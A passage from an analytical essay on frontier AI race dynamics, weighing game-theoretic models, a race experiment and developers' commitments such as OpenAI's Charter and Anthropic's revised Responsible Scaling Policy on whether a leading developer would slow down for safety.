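| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing. Racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. |

The cutoffs come from comparing the extra profit growth from racing with the hazard it brings. A firm that races instead of pacing moves faster by 1 − g. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but both bear the hazard. When the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, both firms are better off racing, and neither has a reason to hold back. When it is larger, both would be better off pacing together.

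If a rival will race whatever the leader does, a leader that slows down gives up the full growth from its own progress, (1 − g)α, and gets nothing back through β. It gains by slowing down only if the hazard is larger than (1 − g)α. When the hazard is above this upper cutoff, fear of disaster is enough to make a selfish leader slow down for a while, even if nobody joins it.

Between the cutoffs, everything depends on what the leader expects of its rival. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. If both firms start level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth

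1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

to each, per unit of its starting profit. Racing forever is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / 2.9 = 0.3448.

In the next case, one firm is on the threshold, the other is 0.1 behind, and the leader considers pacing until the follower catches up. The follower closes the gap at a speed of 1/2, so this takes 0.2 units of time. Meanwhile, the leader's profits stay flat, because the growth from its own progress (2 × 1/2) offsets the loss from its rival's (1). It earns a discounted (1 − exp(−0.6))/3 = 0.1504 before the follower catches up. What comes afterwards is worth exp(−0.6) = 0.5488 times as much as it would be today.

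If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too, and its total is 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396. That is about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it could have had by racing from the start, so slowing down would be a mistake. If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown gives the leader 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699, about 7 per cent more than racing from the start.

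In this model, a longer lead can make a leader less willing to slow down, because the follower slows down only after it catches up, so the leader must first give up its whole lead. If the gap in the calculation above is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the follower takes 0.6 units of time to catch up once the leader slows down. Slowing down at once is then worth 0.3443 to the leader, slightly less than racing forever, even if the follower cooperates after catching up.

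In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows, because it can take precautions and still finish first. Whether this model or Fudenberg and Koh's is closer to reality depends largely on when a follower would be willing to slow down. If the follower would agree to slow down while still behind, the leader could keep some of its lead, and it would no longer have the main reason Fudenberg and Koh's model gives for holding on to a long lead. But the follower would be accepting permanent second place, so it may well refuse.

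A leader far above the threshold has to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and it bears the hazard throughout. Past some distance, waiting is not worthwhile, and the leader races forever. A developer that puts off slowing down until its models are clearly too dangerous may therefore find that stopping is no longer in its interest. At shorter distances, the leader may race a little further and then pause. It does so in one example with g = 0.9 and an effective hazard just above the upper cutoff, even though it starts above the threshold.

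### What secrecy does to restraint

In the model so far, each firm can see how capable its rival is, but real developers see only what their rivals have released. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model by assuming that each firm deploys its work after a fixed lag, L, and that its rival learns of the work only then. A firm that promises to pace can therefore race in secret for L before its rival finds out. By then it is (1 − g)L ahead, and it keeps that advantage even if the rival races from then on.

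Each firm paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and threatens to race forever if it sees otherwise. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, this threat fails at any lag because both firms would rather race. Above the upper cutoff, the firms don't need the threat, and they keep pacing under any amount of secrecy. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard never rises above the upper one, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag L is no longer than some maximum.

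The maximum lag is very sensitive to the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 time units at a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, when α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, r = 3 and the hazard is constant above the threshold. (One time unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.) Cheating is more tempting when the danger is only moderate, so the firms have to be able to catch it much sooner.

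This would give a developer a practical reason to let outsiders monitor its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the company, such as METR staff. A firm that shows its rival what it is building gives up the chance to cheat, but the rival then has less reason to fear that it will.

Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, warn that information about capabilities can be dangerous. The two results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose precautions only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so a firm that can see its rival can make its own restraint conditional on the rival's. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if developers have first agreed on how to respond when one of them speeds up. Without such an agreement, it could mainly show them how close the race is.

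The extension assumes that models create neither profit nor danger until deployment, which is a serious weakness. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. The calculation may therefore underestimate both the risk and the benefit to a firm that cheats with secret models.

### Waiting is not research

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do. A leader can pause to give safety time to catch up, but it cannot speed this up by doing safety research. That is the model's largest limitation for studying how a developer could use its lead.

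In their results, faster safety progress makes pacing an equilibrium in more situations and racing in fewer, which indicates how valuable research might be. Suppose the hazard is 0.6 everywhere above the threshold, with α = 2 and β = 1 as before.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Racing only |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing and pacing |
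| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Pacing only |

When firms that pace must move at a quarter of their full speed (g = 1/4), the danger is too small to justify losing that much speed. At g = 3/4 they give up only a quarter of their speed, and a leader would slow down for a time even if its rival didn't. A leader that could raise g by spending its lead on research might therefore change what its rival wants to do, which would be a much stronger reason to slow down than any in the model.

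A leader might not take it. Both firms share the threshold, so the follower would benefit from the leader's safety research without contributing, and each firm might wait for the other to do it. Safety researchers may also need highly capable models to study, in which case g would fall if the frontier slowed too much.

The type of research matters too. Fudenberg and Koh found that a lower hazard favours racing. Researchers might make models above the threshold less likely to cause a disaster without moving the threshold, perhaps by catching more failures before they spread. This would lower the effective hazard, so firms that would have paced may race instead. This resembles Stafford and colleagues' result that safer technology can encourage recklessness. Such research isn't necessarily harmful overall, since it also prevents disasters, but faster development could offset some of the benefit.

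The model also assumes that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, Fudenberg and Koh note, pacing would be easier to sustain. The model has only two firms, whereas a real leader would have to worry about several rivals, any of which might refuse to slow down. Nobody has measured α, β, g or the hazard for AI companies. The numbers in the examples only illustrate how the model works, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't use them to work out which of the three regions they are in.

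### Do people who are ahead take fewer risks?

Real companies and the people who run them may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an AI race game for money. The game is based on an earlier model by Han and others, *To regulate or not* (2019), which assumes that unsafe developers move faster and that a setback hurts only the developer that cut corners.

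Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round. If the other player chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. If the other player chose Unsafe, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

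Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Someone in the 90 per cent group who won after choosing Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Each player could see the other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

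The analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about equally often. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount. The regression and discussion indicate that this group chose Unsafe more often, although one figure caption describes the opposite.

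They then searched the data for other patterns, the clearest of which was imitation. In their fullest analysis, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this raises the chance to about 65 per cent.

The result about leaders is weaker. The same analysis gives a coefficient of −0.296 for each step by which a player was ahead, with p = 0.048. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 43 per cent of the time with one more step of lead. But the estimate changes with the form of the analysis:

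| Analysis | Coefficient for each step ahead | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Previous choices and position, entered separately | 0.106 | p < 0.1 |
| The same, plus the player's first-round choice | 0.065 | Not significant |
| Previous choices and position, with interactions | −0.238 | p = 0.113 |
| The same, plus the player's first-round choice | −0.296 | p = 0.048 |

The two analyses with interactions let the effect of being ahead vary with what both players did in the previous round. The negative coefficients, which mean that players chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were, apply only when both had just chosen Safe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a further coefficient of 0.466 (p = 0.011) is added, giving −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170. In that case, being further ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

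This is weak evidence that leaders slow down. The result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it comes from one of several analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. They also warn that their coefficients don't establish causation, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

The rules of the game make position particularly hard to interpret. Everyone starts level and moves at one of two speeds, so a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. Leaders are therefore more likely to be people who like choosing Unsafe, which could hide a real tendency to relax once ahead. The last analysis in the table partly corrects for this by including the first choice, and it does give the most negative estimate. A developer that leads because it has better researchers might behave quite differently.

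Leaders in the experiment also face an easier choice than a real developer does. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win, and in a nine-round race it carries a risk of only 10 per cent, even in the 90 per cent group. Once half a step ahead, a player can choose Safe for the rest of the race without further risk to its own prize, and it keeps its whole lead unless the opponent starts choosing Unsafe.

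## How much one developer's restraint achieves

When a leader slows down on its own, its models become less dangerous, but its rivals go on building theirs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers three equal developers whose race has a 75 per cent probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan calculates that the probability would fall to 57 per cent if one of them almost stopped capability research, and to 6 per cent if a common rule made all three do so.

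### Compute, knowledge and danger

Each developer in the model divides its own compute, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent. The developer chooses one capability research share, x, for the whole race, and customers get the rest. Full speed means x is 50 per cent, which leaves 45 per cent for customers.

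The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The first half of the distance takes 15 months and the second half takes three, because progress accelerates as compute grows and AI systems help with the research.

Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Cutting research therefore delays a developer less than one might expect. It arrives after

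T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)) months,

so halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent moves arrival from 18 months to 22.1.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard at every later stage:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the hazard from having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates each month. The hazard from training a more capable model is k, which accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. With a 5 per cent safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

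A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each one. If it learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous models and make a catastrophe more likely.

Gan measures the net effect as the value of a month, V, which is how much the cumulative hazard, H, falls if every developer arrives a month later. H is the sum of the hazard over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed V is 8.3 per cent, so delaying every developer by a month lowers H by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

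### The price of one more month

A catastrophe at any developer leaves all of them with nothing. If none happens, each developer ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Gan sets the prize at 3B, so with three developers it makes up half of the industry's value (π = 0.5). Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a rival by e^κ, with κ = 0.075. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three were level.

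Suppose that one of N level developers considers arriving a month later.

- It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it r = 0.25 per cent.
- Its chance of winning falls by κ(N − 1)/N², which is 1.67 percentage points for N = 3. Since the prize is worth 3B, this costs it 0.05B. Its expected payoff was B + 3B/3 = 2B, so it loses 2.5 per cent. The general formula for this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N.
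- Only its own part of the industry's hazard falls, so the cumulative hazard drops by V/N.

The delay is worthwhile for the developer if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that V has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, one that is racing would accept another month of delay only if V is at least 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule delays everyone equally, so nobody's odds of winning change and the hazard falls by the full V. Developers setting such a rule together would accept another month whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 per cent, which is one thirty-third of the threshold for a racing developer.

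| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, and the race still ends after 69 months only because compute keeps growing. By then compute has doubled more than eleven times, so 0.06 per cent of it is over three times the compute each racing developer put into research at the start.

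The 69-month figure also depends on nobody outside the rule catching up. The best Chinese model of summer 2026 was about four months behind the American leader. If the American developers could delay by only four months, they could all cut their research share from 50 to 25 per cent, which by Gan's figures would lower the risk only to 66 per cent.

### One developer against two racing rivals

The first four columns below show Gan's results when one developer commits to a lower research share and its two rivals do whatever suits them best. The last column follows from the formulas for arrival dates and odds.

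| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if the same limit bound everyone | Restrained developer's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In the last row, the developer gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize and achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would. Most of that comes from its own models. Each developer contributes a third of the hazard, so if the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent. The rivals' slowdown, which delays them by just two months, lowers the risk by only about four more points.

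The rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning, and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe. But better odds also give them a reason to speed up, since an extra month of speed changes the outcome most when a contest is close to even. For small amounts of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down if Π/B is larger than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is smaller. This threshold rises with N, so rivals are more likely to speed up when there are more of them. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the only rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown gets no response. With five, the prize would have to be worth more than 15 times B for rivals to slow down.

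These developers start level, so none of them has a lead to spend. The same formulas suggest that a lead would make little difference to a developer's willingness to delay. Each month of delay worsens a developer's odds, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.1 per cent if it is a year ahead of both rivals and by 2.5 per cent if it is level with them.

A voluntary pledge by all three developers to follow the common rule wouldn't last either. At a research share of 0.06 per cent, another month is worth only 0.25 per cent to the whole industry, far below the racing hurdle, so each developer would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on safety controls and audits, doesn't limit research shares, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

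### More safety research at full speed

Developers could also do more safety research without agreeing to slow down. Gan tests this by imposing a higher safety share on all three developers while they keep racing.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
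| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety compute still leaves the risk above one half, partly because the developers respond by racing faster. More knowledge makes each month of delay less valuable, so V falls below the hurdle, and they raise their research share until V clears it again or they run out of compute. The faster race adds about eight points to the risk, which would be about 46 per cent under Gan's equations if they had stayed at 50 per cent research. The larger problem is that knowledge has little time to build up in 18 months, and more compute doesn't speed it up by much. The model assumes that half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times the compute makes learning only 1.6 times as fast.

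In the racing model, serving customers earns a developer nothing. A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), assigns a value to customer services and examines whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. It models a single developer under a regulator, with the same 18 months and 75 per cent. If customers give up the equivalent of about 2.1 months of service, and most of the extra safety research happens early, the risk falls to 51 per cent. Capability research continues at full speed, so the developer arrives no later than before.

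A leader would give up little by doing that, since it would lose sales but keep its technical lead. If one developer of three did it and kept what it learned to itself, averaging the three hazards gives an overall risk of about 69 per cent. Cutting its research share to 10 per cent would reduce the risk slightly more, but would lower its chance of the prize from 33 to 19 per cent. If it published what it learned and its rivals could apply all of it, the risk could approach 51 per cent, though the rivals might offset some of that reduction by racing faster.

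Taking compute for safety research from customers sometimes does more harm than taking it from capability research. The better choice depends largely on how much of the compute used for capability research could serve customers once that research is finished. If most of it could, delaying the finish harms customers a lot, and the compute for safety research should come from their current share. In Gan's baseline, taking it from capability research does less harm if customers would end up with less than about 64 per cent of the compute.

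### More developers, or one shared frontier

In the racing model, a fourth developer makes the other three more reckless. With two developers, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month, their research share is 11 per cent and the risk is 53 per cent. These figures rise to 8.3, 50 and 75 per cent with three developers, and to 10.6, 95 and 81 per cent with four. Each additional developer is one more rival to take the prize from, and makes each developer's own research a smaller part of the total danger.

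The second effect arises because Gan assumes that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same regardless of the number of developers and is divided among them. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three developers, and with more than three, each may slow down. Total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five, the most Gan tested.

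Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that does a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that leaves the race suffers just as much from a catastrophe as one that stays, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

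The critical number also determines whether more resources can lower the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can still lower the risk because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but with many firms it raises the risk. A government that restricts compute could therefore make a race between two developers more dangerous.

Other models give different results on the effect of adding competitors. Polborn (2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can make firms deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but can also make them wait so that a rival tries it first. In this model, firms race more when their technologies are similar, and those of today's leading developers are fairly similar.

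Gan's most surprising result is that developers slow down without any rule about speed if they all publish their capability findings immediately. They then work from one shared frontier, so nobody can get ahead and research no longer improves anyone's odds of winning the prize. Each developer's research instead moves the whole industry. If a developer contributes a third of the progress, increasing its research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as a common increase would, and raises the shared hazard by a third as much. Because both effects shrink by the same factor, the condition is the same as under a common rule, V = r, and the developers slow to an average research share of 0.06 per cent.

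In practice, a developer could publish late or withhold its best findings, and either would restore some of the reward for moving fast. The model leaves out the help that publication would give foreign rivals. It also omits deliberate misuse of published methods, because the only danger it counts is AI systems escaping human control. A developer that publishes everything has no lead left to spend later if the others don't reciprocate.

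### How much the numbers depend on

The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the three developers come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement. Gan also tries 25 per cent. The racing hurdle then falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent. Coordination therefore reduces it by 21 points instead of 69.

The importance of the prize is also largely an assumption. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into research and sets κ so that this is their best choice. Discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 per cent, so the contest must account for the rest. Halving κ would reduce research to 8 per cent of compute and put the risk at 49 per cent, while doubling it would raise research to 95 per cent of compute.

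No value of κ reproduces the race the model is meant to explain when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the shared hazard alone then push developers beyond a research share of 50 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates don't assume a fast takeoff, so the right figure for this scenario should be higher, but the model still works only for readers who think the risk is higher than the typical researcher does. No value of κ works for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months either. With a nine-month takeoff, for example, V peaks at a research share of 16 per cent and falls beyond it. A developer whose rivals chose 50 per cent would then do better by slowing almost to a halt, or by racing as fast as possible, than by matching them.

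The model fixes the share of compute that developers spend on safety, which seriously limits its use for studying whether they would choose to do safety research. If developers could choose the share, they would move all the compute that serves customers into safety, because the model leaves out revenue. For the same reason, four or five racing developers in the model can spend 95 per cent of their compute on capability research and 5 per cent on safety, leaving none for paying customers.

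Finally, each developer chooses its research share once, so none can slow down for six months, see what the others do and then decide whether to continue. The estimate that one developer achieves 27 per cent of the gain from a common rule therefore excludes any reciprocity that might develop during the race.

### Whether restraint hands the lead to someone worse

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, a less careful company would take its place. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, quotes the company as saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

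Gan's result can't settle this, because all the developers in the model are equally careful. The model also adds up the danger from every developer, so one that nearly stops removes almost a third of the total whatever the others do. If most of the danger comes from whichever developer finishes first, the restrained developer's safer AI models would hardly reduce the risk. Only the rivals' slower pace would reduce it much, and at their research share of 35 per cent the risk would be about 71 per cent, not 57. If the new front-runner were also less careful than the old one, the risk could rise above 75 per cent.

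However, a developer's belief that it is more careful than its competitors is poor evidence that it is. As Lawfare points out, each company may believe this, and at most one of them can be right.

The objection also assumes that it matters a great deal who wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rivalry between military powers, gives reasons to doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. It also argues that racing makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. If the paper is right, a careful developer gives up less by coming second.

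Researchers also disagree about whether rivals would race regardless. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* challenges the familiar argument that if we don't build it, they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is high enough, even a selfish leader gains by slowing down while its rival races. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more favourable to restraint than Gan's. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to more caution and more investment in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and they may all end up better off. Polborn's earlier model is less encouraging for a careful developer, because the most reckless player's preferences alone determine how recklessly everyone behaves.

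A pause might also change what rivals believe. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* suggests that Elon Musk, who has often called superintelligence very dangerous, might cooperate if another company got serious about pausing. Giving up the lead is stronger evidence that a developer takes the danger seriously than signing an open letter. Gan's model doesn't include this effect, because every developer in it already knows the hazard, but its equations can be used to estimate how much persuasion could matter. If the developers came to believe that the full-speed risk was 78 per cent instead of 75, they would cut their research share from 50 to about 35 per cent, which is as large as the rivals' response when a competitor almost stops. Such a strong reaction to three percentage points partly reflects the model's fragility. A sceptical rival might also conclude that the leader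 had run into technical trouble.

A little evidence suggests that restraint spreads. Players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han imitated each other, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, so a leader that lets its rival draw closer might make that rival less inclined to develop unsafely. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated hundreds of developers who influence one another. Unsafe development became less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, and the paper concluded that changing the behaviour of a small minority could change everyone else's. The frontier has only a handful of developers, so this result may apply better to the many smaller companies that follow a leader's practices than to the leader's closest rivals.

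Fudenberg and Koh offer a more selfish reason to pause alone. The rival also loses everything in a disaster, so it has its own incentive to hold back. But in their pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up. A rival that intended to overtake the leader would do the same, so a leader that paused in the hope of starting joint restraint would learn which kind of rival it faced only after its lead was gone.

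## What leading developers have promised and done

A leader could slow down more safely if its rivals had promised not to overtake it. OpenAI made such a promise in 2018, and the leading developers have since written several more about how they will treat competitors. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons, but what they did was hard to predict from their earlier promises.

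### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

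The Charter's promise applies when the company is a follower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, followers hold back only after they have caught up. If the follower stopped earlier, as the Charter requires, the leader could pause without losing any of its lead over that company and would gain the follower's staff and chips for safety research, though other rivals could still catch up.

OpenAI has not invoked the clause, and in November 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic. Anthropic seems the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 to concentrate on safety. But OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is about to succeed, and it can also say that Anthropic isn't ahead. When the difference between two companies' best models is within measurement error, neither company can show that the other will finish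 first. The clause is therefore hardest to apply in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI was worried about.

### Anthropic's promises with and without a lead

Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whether or not it was ahead of its rivals. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A company that kept this promise while level with its rivals would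 have to drop out of the race, in Carlsmith's sense, whenever its safeguards weren't ready.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" lists the circumstances in which Anthropic will go further. The table gives the terms from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

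| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry | Yes, as long as it needs to, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
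| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to develop one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To reduce overall risk at least as much as those competitors do, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |
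| Anything else, such as a close race with a careless competitor | To "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer | No |

The top row describes a promise to spend a lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and its safety argument needed four more months of work, it would have to delay for four months. If the work needed eight months, it would have to delay only until its lead was no longer significant, and could then continue without a finished argument. This promise is easier to keep than the old one because Anthropic never has to accept falling behind. Anthropic could also spend the delay applying protections it already understands instead of doing safety research, provided that they support a strong enough argument.

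The delay in the second row applies only if every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument. If OpenAI and Google can both do so and Anthropic can't, Anthropic must wait until it has matched them. But if a careless fourth company is about to develop an equally capable model, Anthropic no longer has to wait.

"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning. A model qualifies only if Anthropic judges that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which can happen in two ways:

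- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

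Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more compute and better algorithms each multiply progress by three every year, for a combined factor of nine. At double the pace, the combined factor would be 81.

A developer could be a year ahead with a model just below this threshold and not have to delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) used a simpler test, whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In July, Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. If automation only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as in compute growth, the promise to spend a lead might never take effect.

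Anthropic may be getting close to its threshold. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which is based on capabilities as a whole and a comparison with progress before AI contributed much.

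Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article that cites the Financial Times. Even if that part was the threshold for automated research, the top row would also require clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Anthropic could hardly have had such evidence, because OpenAI and Google were so close.

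Anthropic decides which row applies. It expects to often lack the information to be sure and to have to use its best judgement. It doesn't define "soon" or a "significant" lead, and it can't see its competitors' unreleased models. A company that wanted to keep going could therefore usually find grounds for doubting its lead.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and how it affects development plans. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose the company's board.

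Outside reviewers must examine the report on a highly capable model if Anthropic removes important information from the public version. They can publish their disagreement but can't stop the model. The board can change the promises after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026 without restoring the old pledge.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

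Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the pledge is its argument against pausing alone. It adds that careful developers who stopped would lose the ability to do safety research. It writes that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore acted before the pledge had become a serious obstacle.

The company had also hoped that its example would spread and eventually shape the law. It now thinks this worked only in part. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and California and New York passed laws requiring them. But companies and governments still didn't agree on how dangerous particular models were, and governments acted slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company attributes the revision of its pledge to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement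 on federal regulation.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He now favours ambitious public goals over specific commitments. Anthropic sets such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but it doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

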